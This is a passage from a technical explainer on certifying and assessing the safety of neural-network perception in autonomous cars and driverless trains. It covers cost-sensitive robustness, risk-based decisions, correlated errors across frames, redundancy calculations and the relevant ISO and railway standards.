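| Majority vote of the three | 97.9% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft voting, equal weights | 98.3% | 14 | 47 |
| Soft voting, weighted by severity | 98.4% | 11 | 24 |

Weighted soft voting made the fewest errors at both severity levels, so it would still rank first if a severe error counted as more or less than ten minor ones. But the lead is small. When the researchers split the images again at random, weighted soft voting made 14 severe errors, equal weights made 15 and EfficientNetB0 alone made 16. Each network also has a single weight for all signs, so the system can't give extra weight to a network that is particularly good at distinguishing a 30 limit from an 80 limit.

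The difference was larger under a strong attack that searched for harmful pixel changes. Weighted soft voting then made 48 severe errors, compared with 66 for equal weights and 118 for EfficientNetB0 alone, although its accuracy fell to 62%. These test results are not guarantees, but they show that a system can misread more than a third of signs and still make few severe errors.

### The average loss in the worst cases

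*Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* uses monetary costs instead of severity levels. Its cost matrix covers ten GTSRB signs and gives the cost of each confusion in thousands of euros, based on estimates of fines and vehicle damage. The program works out how much acting on each possible label could cost and chooses the label with the lowest risk, instead of simply reporting the class with the highest score.

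The researchers measure risk by the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases, and in their simulations they used the worst 10%. An example with invented losses shows how this differs from an ordinary average. Suppose the outputs for a blurred sign suggest a 94% probability that it is a speed limit sign and a 6% probability that it is a stop sign.

| The car acts as if the sign were | Cost if it is a speed limit | Cost if it is a stop sign | Average cost | Average of the worst 10% |
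|---|---|---|---|---|
| a speed limit | 0 | €100,000 | €6,000 | €60,000 |
| a stop sign | €20,000 | 0 | €18,800 | €20,000 |
| roadworks | €6,000 | €20,000 | €6,840 | €14,400 |

For the first row, the worst 10% consists of the 6% of cases with a stop sign, which cost €100,000 each, and another 4% that cost nothing. Treating the sign as a speed limit has the lowest average cost, but treating it as roadworks, where the car slows down and watches out, does best on the worst-case measure. In the simulations, the program also often chose the construction sign when images were noisy and low-resolution, because its action was the safest when the reading was unreliable.

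As the car approaches, the program averages the risk over successive time intervals, with more weight on recent ones, and acts once the lowest risk falls below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at €10,000, so in the example the car would wait for a closer view. A lower threshold avoids costly mistakes but leaves less time to brake or turn. Without averaging over time, choosing the label with the lowest risk led to the right action nearly 20% more often than choosing the class with the highest score.

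The probabilities in this calculation come from the network's own outputs over a short series of noisy images. Like a vote across video frames, the method therefore helps when readings vary from image to image, but it does not catch the same misreading repeated in every image.

### Training with a price on each mistake

Costs can also enter the training of a network and the proof of its safety. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, start from the guaranteed lower limit J that bound propagation gives for the margin of the true class over another class. Earlier training methods pushed up these limits for all wrong classes. Zhang and Evans weight each one by its cost C, adding a penalty for every training image:

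log(1 + sum of C × exp(−J) over the costly classes)

Suppose a stop sign has only one costly misreading, "go straight", with a cost of 1. The penalty is about 0.05 if J is 3 and 1.3 if J is −1. Raising the cost to 10 increases the penalty at J = −1 to 3.3, which gives that image more influence on training. A class with a cost of zero adds nothing to the penalty, however low its margin. The ordinary training loss is kept so that the network stays accurate on unaltered images, and a setting called α controls the balance between that loss and the penalty.

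When each class is marked as either dangerous or not, an image passes if J is at least zero for every dangerous class. This test is the cautious shortcut from the glare example, because it compares each dangerous class only with the true one.

Zhang and Evans tested the method on handwritten digits, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 51 out of 255, and on small photographs from CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 2. The table shows the share of relevant images for which the proof failed.

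| Misreading to prevent | Trained against all class changes | Trained against the listed ones |
|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| Any other digit read as 1 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 8 read as any other digit | 22.3% | 5.8% |
| Any odd digit misread | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Frog read as bird | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| Dog read as anything else | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| Any animal read as a vehicle | 16.7% | 7.4% |

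Training helped most when the list was short. It removed about 90% of the failed proofs when the list held one pair of digits, but only about 30% when it held half of all possible pairs. Accuracy on unaltered digits hardly changed, and accuracy on the photographs improved slightly.

The method can also assign different costs to different errors. Zhang and Evans considered a cheque forger and set the cost of reading a digit as a larger one to the square of the difference, so reading 1 as 9 costs 64 and reading 1 as 2 costs 1. The average cost of the errors they could not rule out fell from 2.2 to 0.9 per digit. A similar formula would suit speed limits, where the danger grows with excess speed. Zhang and Evans call both collections toy datasets with no obvious security-related costs, and the proof works only for small networks.

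### The strongest dangerous rival

Randomised smoothing can handle larger networks, and it can use a danger list without any retraining. The standard radius compares the votes for the winning class with those for the runner-up. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, replace the runner-up with the strongest class on the danger list:

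R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_D))

Here p_A is the share of noisy copies the classifier assigns to the true class, and p_D is the share it assigns to the most common dangerous class. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 80% of the noisy copies of a stop sign "stop", 15% "no entry" and 1% "go straight". The remaining 4% go to other harmless classes.

| Rival | Share of votes | Φ⁻¹ | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
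| "No entry", the runner-up | 0.15 | −1.04 | 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.04) = 0.47 |
| "Go straight", the only dangerous class | 0.01 | −2.33 | 0.25 × (0.84 + 2.33) = 0.79 |

The guarantee against the dangerous reading thus reaches about 70% further than the guarantee against any change. At distances between 0.47 and 0.79, the vote may switch to "no entry" but not to "go straight". Even 0.79 is slightly cautious, because it requires "stop" to stay ahead of "go straight". "Stop" and "no entry" together hold 95% of the votes, so one of them must keep at least half of what remains of that share. Accounting for this extends the radius to about 0.82.

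In practice the shares are estimates, so Xin and colleagues divide the accepted risk of error between a lower limit on p_A and upper limits on the votes for each dangerous class. With 10,000 copies and an accepted risk of 0.1%, the radius in the example falls from 0.79 to about 0.75. The usual calculation of the standard radius assumes that every vote not certain to go to "stop" could go to a single rival, rather than estimating the runner-up's share, and gives only 0.40 here. When the dangerous class holds nearly all the remaining votes, this simpler calculation can give the larger radius, so the program computes both and keeps the larger.

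### How much a shorter list gains

Xin and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and measured the share of decisions it could certify up to a distance of 0.5. They trained one network on noisy images without a danger list. For pictures of cats, they certified 22.3% of this network's decisions against all nine wrong classes, 33.6% against "bird", "deer" and "dog", and 50.4% against "dog" alone. The training and the overall accuracy of 65.4% were the same in all three cases, so the increase came only from shortening the list.

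They then added a training method, Margin-CS, that enlarges the radius against the listed classes. The next table compares it with MACER, an earlier method that enlarges the ordinary radius for all classes. Accuracy is the share of all test images that the smoothed classifier certifiably labels correctly at a distance of zero. The last two columns give certified cost-sensitive robustness, the share of relevant images guaranteed against the listed errors up to a distance of 0.5.

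| Listed errors | Accuracy, MACER | Accuracy, Margin-CS | Robustness, MACER | Robustness, Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat read as anything else | 65.9% | 67.5% | 27.3% | 54.8% |
| Bird or deer read as anything else | 65.9% | 67.3% | 29.1% | 46.8% |
| Cat read as dog | 65.8% | 67.3% | 54.3% | 92.4% |
| Cat read as bird, deer or dog | 65.8% | 67.5% | 38.5% | 80.4% |

Xin and colleagues achieved part of this with a simpler change, giving more weight to the sensitive class in an existing training method based on attacks. Robustness reached 53.5% for the first row, almost as much as with Margin-CS, and 80.4% for cats read as dogs, so aiming at a specific pair matters more when the list is short. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the gains over MACER were smaller, about 5 to 17 percentage points, because MACER already certified between 58% and 90% of the decisions.

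Xin and colleagues also compared Margin-CS with the method of Zhang and Evans, again for cats read as dogs but with a distance of 0.25. The older method certified 92.4% of the decisions and Margin-CS 93.5%, but overall accuracy was 61.2% for the older method and 80.9% for Margin-CS. With costs of 1 for "bird", 1 for "deer" and 10 for "dog", the two were closer in accuracy, and Margin-CS had the lower average cost, 2.39 compared with 2.78. The smoothing guarantee covers only the vote, while Zhang and Evans prove a property of the network itself.

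Neither study used a traffic-sign dataset. The closest test is on ImageNet, where Xin and colleagues chose "street sign" and "traffic light" as sensitive classes and report robustness gains of about 15% to 20% across their ImageNet tests. ImageNet treats "street sign" as a single class, so the guarantee covers mistaking a sign for some other object but not reading a stop sign as "go straight".

Their most realistic test used photographs of skin lesions and counted misreading a malignant lesion as benign as ten times worse than the reverse. Margin-CS certified 34.4% of the sensitive decisions, compared with 21.1% for MACER. However, it recognised only 41.3% of the malignant lesions in unaltered photographs, so it still misread most of them as benign.

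### Errors that are common and hard to catch

A danger list shows how harmful each error would be but not how likely it is. In *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (2021), Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg ranked all 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible misreadings of GTSRB signs by how prone a network was to them. They recorded the network's scores for the training images of each class and measured how much the scores for each pair of classes overlapped. They put the quarter of misreadings with the most overlap in the high group and the quarter with the least in the low group.

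The ranking used no test images, but it predicted the test results well. The network misread 388 of 10,000 test images. Of these errors, 284 were in the high group, 103 in the moderate group and one in the low group. The high group also had the most errors after the researchers changed the contrast or brightness, blurred the images or added noise.

They then added classifiers to catch the errors. One recognised only a sign's shape, another only its colours, and others distinguished signs of the same type, such as the various speed limits. If these disagreed with the first network, the system gave no answer. This happened for 5.6% of the images, and the error rate among the answers given fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

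| Proneness to the misreading | Errors on test images | Caught | Errors with added noise | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 284 | 79% | 564 | 69% |
| Moderate | 103 | 94% | 197 | 88% |
| Low | 1 | 100% | 27 | 100% |

Of the 65 errors that remained on the original test images, 59 were in the high group. Extra classifiers therefore remove the unusual errors first and leave many of the common ones.

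Common errors are often harmless, as when the network mistakes one warning triangle for another. But speed limit signs share the same shape and colours, and confusing them can be dangerous. The N-version researchers give a 20 limit read as a 70 limit as an example of a frequent error. The shape and colour classifiers cannot tell these signs apart, so preventing the error depends on the classifier that separates the limits. A stop sign is easier to protect because it is the only octagon in the collection. If intensive training or proofs are practical for only a few pairs, an engineer should probably start with those that are both dangerous and in the high group.

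### When the danger depends on the road

A fixed list treats a mistake as equally dangerous everywhere. A car that wrongly sees a stop sign on an empty village street loses a few seconds, but the same mistake on a motorway could cause a rear-end crash. Under both the severity grades and the euro costs, mistaking a speed limit for a stop sign is serious on either road. The safe response to an uncertain reading also depends on the car. Agarwal and colleagues suggest handing over to the driver if the car still has one on call, and say that a highly automated car needs a detailed review of its possible hazards.

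One reply is to use a different list of dangerous classes for each situation. With smoothing, this takes little extra calculation because the radius for a list is the smallest of the radii for the classes on it. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier classifies 80% of the noisy copies of a 100 speed-limit sign correctly, 12% as an 80 limit, 3% as "stop" and 1% as a 120 limit.

| Situation | Danger list | Radius |
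|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 120 | 0.79 |
| Motorway traffic | 120, stop | 0.68 |
| Motorway, lorry close behind | 120, stop, 80 | 0.50 |

The engineer counts the votes once and can then calculate the radius for each list, provided that the confidence limits allow for all the classes tested. Pairwise margins from a proof work in the same way. However, the car must identify its situation correctly, and an outdated map or an undetected lorry could make it apply the wrong list. The cautious alternative is a single list of every error that is dangerous in any situation. That list may be long, and as it grows to include nearly all the wrong classes, requirement 2 becomes almost the same as requirement 1 and loses its advantage.

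### Lists made by hand

People can also leave a dangerous pair off the list or grade it too low, as may have happened with the stop sign read as "go right". A proof would still be correct, but it would not cover that pair. With 1,806 pairs to grade, some mistakes are likely.

It would be safer to treat every misreading as dangerous unless someone has written down why it is harmless. Starting from the car's actions also makes it easier to decide which misreadings are dangerous. The perception-risk study assigns each sign an action, such as slowing down with caution, and several signs share one. Confusing two signs with the same action is harmless, so people mainly have to judge the far smaller number of confusions between actions. This only works if the actions are detailed enough. A 30 limit and an 80 limit both mean "adjust the speed", but confusing them is dangerous.

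### Errors that move elsewhere

A classifier that labels every picture "stop" never makes a dangerous error on a stop sign, so it meets requirement 2 for all of them, but it would be useless on a road. Training against selected errors can push a network partly toward this behavior, because the easiest way to avoid missing stop signs is to report them more often.

When Xin and colleagues raised the weight of the robustness terms in training from 1 to 6, the certified share of sensitive decisions rose from 22% to 81%, but overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. They chose a weight of 3, which gave a certified share of 51% and an accuracy of 67%. Zhang and Evans found the same trade-off when they increased α, and accepted only digit networks with an error rate below 4%.

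A minimum accuracy limits the damage but does not show where the new errors fall. To find them, the engineer has to include false stops in the lists for other signs and compare the full confusion matrix before and after training. Graded penalties help to balance the two directions, but a single total can improve even when severe errors increase. If a severe error counts 10 points and a minor one counts 1, a network that makes 20 fewer minor errors and one more severe error improves its score by 10 points. Separate limits for each level prevent this, for example at most 1 in 10,000 for severe errors and 1 in 100 for minor ones.

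## From one safe decision to a safe vehicle

All the methods so far judge one reading of one image, but a car reads a sign many times as it approaches and combines the readings before deciding whether to brake. An engineer with a bound for a single reading still has to work out what it implies for the whole car. The weak point in that step is usually the assumption that readings fail independently.

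### Three readings of the same sign

Suppose the car reads a stop sign in three frames and acts on the class that at least two of them report. If each frame fails with probability 2%, independently of the others, the vote fails with probability

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012

or 0.12%. In the glare example, however, a reading is dangerous whenever the glare exceeds 9.8, and glare that strong will usually still be there a tenth of a second later. If all three frames have the same glare, they fail together and the figure stays at 2%.

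There are also cases in between. In every row of this table, the average failure probability per frame is 2%, and failures in different frames are independent for a given level of glare. The rows differ only in how the failures are spread across approaches to the sign.

| Approaches with difficult glare | Failure probability per frame in those approaches | Vote fails, over all approaches |
|---|---|---|
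| 100% | 2% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 4% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 2.5% | 80% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 100% | 2.0% |

Voting makes the results slightly worse when a frame in difficult glare is more likely to be wrong than right. A test on unrelated single images can't distinguish these rows, even though their results differ by a factor of up to 19, so the engineer has to record whole approaches.

A stricter rule has the same problem. If the car drives on only when all three frames show "go straight", the failure probability is 8 in a million if the frames are independent, but still 2% if the same glare affects all three.

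Whether errors repeat depends on their cause. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a sensor that mismeasures the position of an oncoming car. The paper treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent, whereas an error caused by the car's poorly reflecting surface recurs in every frame. For traffic signs, sensor noise changes from frame to frame, while faded paint, dirt and a bent post stay the same throughout the approach.

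### Replacing the camera with a table

No formula describes every image a car's camera could capture on a drive, so researchers check the whole system by replacing the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. The table might give the probability that the detector reports an obstacle at each distance. The brakes and the control rules follow known equations. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability of a collision from all the sequences of events that lead to one.

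Small errors in the table can multiply. Suppose a car has three chances to read a stop sign, fails at them with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2%, and runs the sign only if it fails every time. The probability that it runs the sign is then 1 in 10,000. If the test data are also compatible with failure probabilities of 14%, 8% and 4%, the probability could be as high as 4.5 in 10,000.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, object that earlier tables treated measured frequencies as exact. Those tables also used one probability for a whole range of distances, although a detector gets steadily better as the car approaches. Their method makes the table cautious in three steps:

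1. Divide the distances into bins and count how often the detector reports the obstacle in each.
2. Replace each frequency with a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval.
3. Fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much it changes within each bin, and widen the interval by that amount at both ends.

The model checker lets each probability take any value in its interval and reports the lowest and highest resulting probability of a safe drive. Each interval needs a higher confidence level when there are more bins. With ten bins, 95% confidence in the whole result requires 99.5% confidence in each interval, so that the risks of error add up to at most 5%.

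Choosing a bin width involves a compromise. In one test, Cleaveland and colleagues use an artificial detector that detects an obstacle at 35 metres half the time. Near that distance, its detection probability changes by about 2.5 percentage points per metre. The next table assumes 200 readings per metre over a 50-metre range and 95% confidence overall.

| Bin width | Readings in the bin | Confidence interval | Change within the bin | Final range |
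|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1,000 | 45.5% to 54.5% | 12.4 points | 33% to 67% |
| 1 m | 200 | 38% to 62% | 2.5 points | 36% to 64% |
| 0.2 m | 40 | 22% to 78% | 0.5 points | 22% to 78% |

Wide bins need a large correction for the change inside them, and narrow bins contain too few readings.

The theorem guarantees, at the chosen confidence level, that the true probability of a safe drive lies between the two reported limits. It assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the real detector does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their tests and leave the theory for later work. A detector that suddenly fails at one distance, perhaps because the sun reflects off the sign there, could violate the assumption without the curve showing it.

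### Braking in a simulator

In both case studies, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) starts 50 metres from a stationary obstacle and has to stop at least 5 metres short of it. The car brakes only while the detector reports the obstacle. With the artificial detector, the calculated range contained the true probability of safety for every bin width. Without the widening in step 3, it did so only for very narrow bins.

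The other study used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and a version of the YOLO11 network as the detector. The researchers made 500 drives at a constant 6 metres per second, which gave 181,000 readings for the table. They then made another 500 drives with automatic braking to measure how often the car actually crashed.

The system crashed 330 times, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the crash probability. The cautious table gave a range that included this whole interval at every bin width, though its limits became very loose for wide bins. A table of plain frequencies never gave a range that contained the true value. The system was plainly unsafe, so the study tests the calculation rather than demonstrating a safe car.

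This method assumes independence in two places. The Clopper-Pearson interval requires independent readings, but the 181,000 readings come from only 500 drives, about 360 from each. The model also draws a result from the table independently at every time step, so it cannot distinguish a detector that misses one car in ten for the whole approach from one that misses every car in a tenth of the frames, even though the first is much more dangerous.

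An engineer can reduce the second problem by making the lasting condition part of the model. The stop sign model would need a separate table for each glare level, with the level fixed during an approach. The tables would show certain failure above a glare level of 9.8 and no failure below it, and the model checker would return 2% instead of 0.12%. But each extra condition needs its own test data. Speed may be one such condition, because the researchers filled the table at 6 metres per second and applied it at 20, where a real camera would blur the picture more.

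### Six channels on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates the risk for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. A hazard is an obstacle that the system fails to report, and the target is fewer than 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour, or one in about 1,100 years of continuous operation.

They use redundant channels, each with its own camera and image-processing program. Two channels form a module. One of them uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and the module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train has three such modules and brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. A missed obstacle therefore normally requires six channels to miss it at once. The calculation runs as follows:

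- An obstacle or a badly degraded picture occurs twice a day, or 2/24 times per hour.
- Each channel misses 4% of them.
- Both channels in a module miss 0.04² = 0.0016.
- All three modules miss 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
- The hazard rate is 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is almost 300 times better than the target. A single module would have a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than a thousand times the target. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its own factors but also misses the target.) Gleirscher and colleagues expect no channel to achieve a miss rate below 2% with the technology of the time, so the design depends on redundancy.

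Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the channels fail independently. They may not, since a grey rock on grey ballast at dusk could easily be harder than average for every camera on the train. The result is extremely sensitive to such shared failures. If all six channels miss the same one obstacle in 830,000, those misses alone reach the failure rate the target allows. Each channel misses one obstacle in 25, so at most one in 33,000 of its misses may be common to all six.

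The argument that the channels' hardware is independent is that they have separate cameras, processors, wiring and power supplies. For the software, the researchers propose using an algorithm to mark the pixels that determined each channel's answer, then a chi-squared test to check whether the two channels' marks are related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure.

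This is weak evidence for what the calculation requires. Two programs can rely on different pixels and still both miss an obstacle that has almost no contrast with the track. Passing the test also means only that no relationship appeared in the sample. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that joint misses are rarer than one in 830,000 would take about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss. At two a day, one train would take about 3,400 years to encounter that many, so nearly all would have to come from staged or simulated scenes.

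Gleirscher and colleagues treat fog, snow and sandstorms differently because these can affect every camera. They expect at least one channel to detect that its picture is unusable and raise an error, which leads to an emergency stop. Detecting a shared cause of failure is much safer than assuming there is none, but it works only for causes the designers have thought of.

The design also relies on braking being safe. The calculation covers missed obstacles but not false alarms, which become more frequent with six channels. A false alarm only delays a freight train, but wrongly detecting a stop sign can be dangerous for a car, so a car can't simply act on the most severe warning from any channel. Severity-weighted voting accounts for both kinds of error, but it also fails when the networks make the same mistake.

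### Arguing from patterns of errors

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Its top claim might be that the number of crashes stays below some limit, while the evidence at the bottom might be a network's error rate on test images. Salay and colleagues found that existing safety cases left out the steps in between, and proposed a template for those steps.

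The template is built on hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that would lead to a crash in it. The probability of a crash through one pattern is the product of three factors:

- how often the situation occurs
- how likely the errors are in that situation
- how likely a crash is once both have occurred

The engineer adds up the patterns and includes an allowance for unidentified ones. For single frames, the template assigns each true output a set of hazardous wrong outputs, which is the same idea as a danger list.

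Salay and colleagues consider an automated car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The automated car checks for other vehicles ten times a second with a LiDAR detector called PointPillars. At the worst moment, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, causes a collision. The tracking software keeps a vehicle in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A collision therefore happens only if the detector misses the stopped car in at least 14 frames, out of at most 55 during the approach.

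| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.2 in 100,000 | 2.1 in 1,000 |
| Share of scenes, upper limit | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two columns by their shares gives about 1 in 10,000 for each approach to a stopped car. The study assumes one such approach at every junction, junctions 500 metres apart, and a crash whenever there are 14 misses. Under these assumptions, this pattern alone could cause up to one crash per 5,000 km. The paper expresses the result as a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which is about 0.008 per hour at 36,000 frames an hour.

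Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of this figure, although the detector performed slightly better in them, because 67 frames leave the miss rate very uncertain. If 1,479 crowded frames had produced the same miss rate, the total would have been about nine times lower. However, the approximate formula used for the upper limit is too optimistic for such a small sample. The Clopper-Pearson method puts the limit at about 15% instead of 11%, which makes the total about 16 times higher. An advantage of the template is that it shows where more testing would help most.

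The calculation of 14 misses in 55 frames assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 is invisible to the detector throughout the approach, the pattern occurs in at least 1 in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated total.

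The same reasoning applies to a misread stop sign. With the brakes in this example, a car at 40 km/h has to start braking 31 metres before the line to stop comfortably, or 22 metres before it if it brakes as hard as it can. It travels between these two points in 0.8 seconds, or about eight frames. If the classifier stops reporting "go straight" within those frames, the car can still stop in time by braking hard, but if the misreading lasts longer, it overruns the line. The engineer therefore needs to know the probability of a whole run of wrong readings, and has to measure it on runs of frames.

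### When a decision cannot be certified in time

A verifier may run out of time, a vote among noisy copies of an input may be too close to be decisive, or a monitor may report that a picture lies outside the conditions covered by a proof. The car then has a classification without a guarantee and needs a safe way to continue. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, expect a role for classifiers that decline to answer when an input falls outside the domain for which their error rates are known.

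Halving a car's speed can roughly triple the time it has to certify a decision. Suppose the car from the last example first sees a sign 60 metres before the line. At 40 km/h, it has 2.6 seconds before it must start braking. If it slows to 20 km/h at once, its stopping distance falls from 31 metres to 8, and the time available grows to about 8 seconds. Certifying a single photograph against changes in brightness and contrast took 2.7 seconds in the smoothing tests described earlier, so by slowing down the car could finish two certificates instead of none.

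Looking again helps if the conditions have changed, so a closer view or a different angle is more useful than ten more frames in the same glare. A map also helps, because its errors have different causes from the camera's.

Handing over to a driver also takes time. The braking system in the CARLA study assumes an average reaction time of two seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 22 metres. A driver who has not been watching the road will need longer, and a car with no driver has to stop on its own.

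The fallback must also be rare enough to be safe. The best smoothing results for brightness and contrast left nearly one photograph in five uncertified. If road signs gave similar results, a car that slowed for every uncertified reading would slow at nearly one sign in five, with other vehicles behind it. The safety case has to include crashes caused by this slowing. A stable but wrong reading is a separate problem, because it can be certified and never trigger the fallback.

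### What the standards ask for

For cars, the main standard on this problem is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers systems that can cause harm even though nothing in them is broken. Its introduction lists lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as one cause and notes that this is relevant to machine learning. Deliberate attacks fall under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so which standard applies also depends on whether the input is disturbed by an attacker or by natural conditions such as weather.

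The goal of ISO 21448 is the absence of unreasonable risk. The standard has clauses on setting acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and on evaluating known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Other clauses cover restricting a function and handing over control, which correspond to the fallbacks above. The introduction lists technical reviews, simulation and long-term vehicle tests as examples of suitable measures. It does not mention formal proof or give a maximum misclassification rate. The 2022 edition is current, and ISO began work on a draft of the second edition in July 2026.

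ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a specification for AI systems in cars. It organises the evidence as an assurance argument, much like a safety case, with clauses on categories of evidence, the design of thresholds, and the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments. None of its main clauses is specifically about formal proof, and its published scope sets no misclassification limit. ISO states that the document does not cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. A manufacturer with a proof about a sign classifier would therefore have to explain how the proof supports the argument for the whole car.

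Requiring a calculated error probability for a classifier would go beyond what older standards demand of ordinary software. Kaindl and Kramer point out that ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, relies on rigorous development and includes no explicit estimate of the probability that software fails. IEC 61508-3, a more general standard for safety-related software, does not require one either. Kaindl and Kramer propose bounding a classifier's error rate from its training data and using that bound to calculate the hazard rate of the whole system, but they concede that the bounds available in 2020 were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors.

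Railways use numerical targets for the hourly rate of a hazard, not for a classifier's error rate. The train study's target of 10⁻⁷ is the one associated with the second-highest of four safety levels. Under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts as an argument only against random hardware faults, so Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that existing railway standards are not enough to certify their design. They turn to ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which allows for errors caused by imperfect learning but sets no numerical targets of this kind.

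An engineer who starts from an hourly target has to derive the classifier's limit from it. If a car had to meet the train's target and passed ten stop signs an hour, it could run at most one sign in 100 million because of a misreading. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence by sampling alone would take about 300 million independent approaches without a failure.
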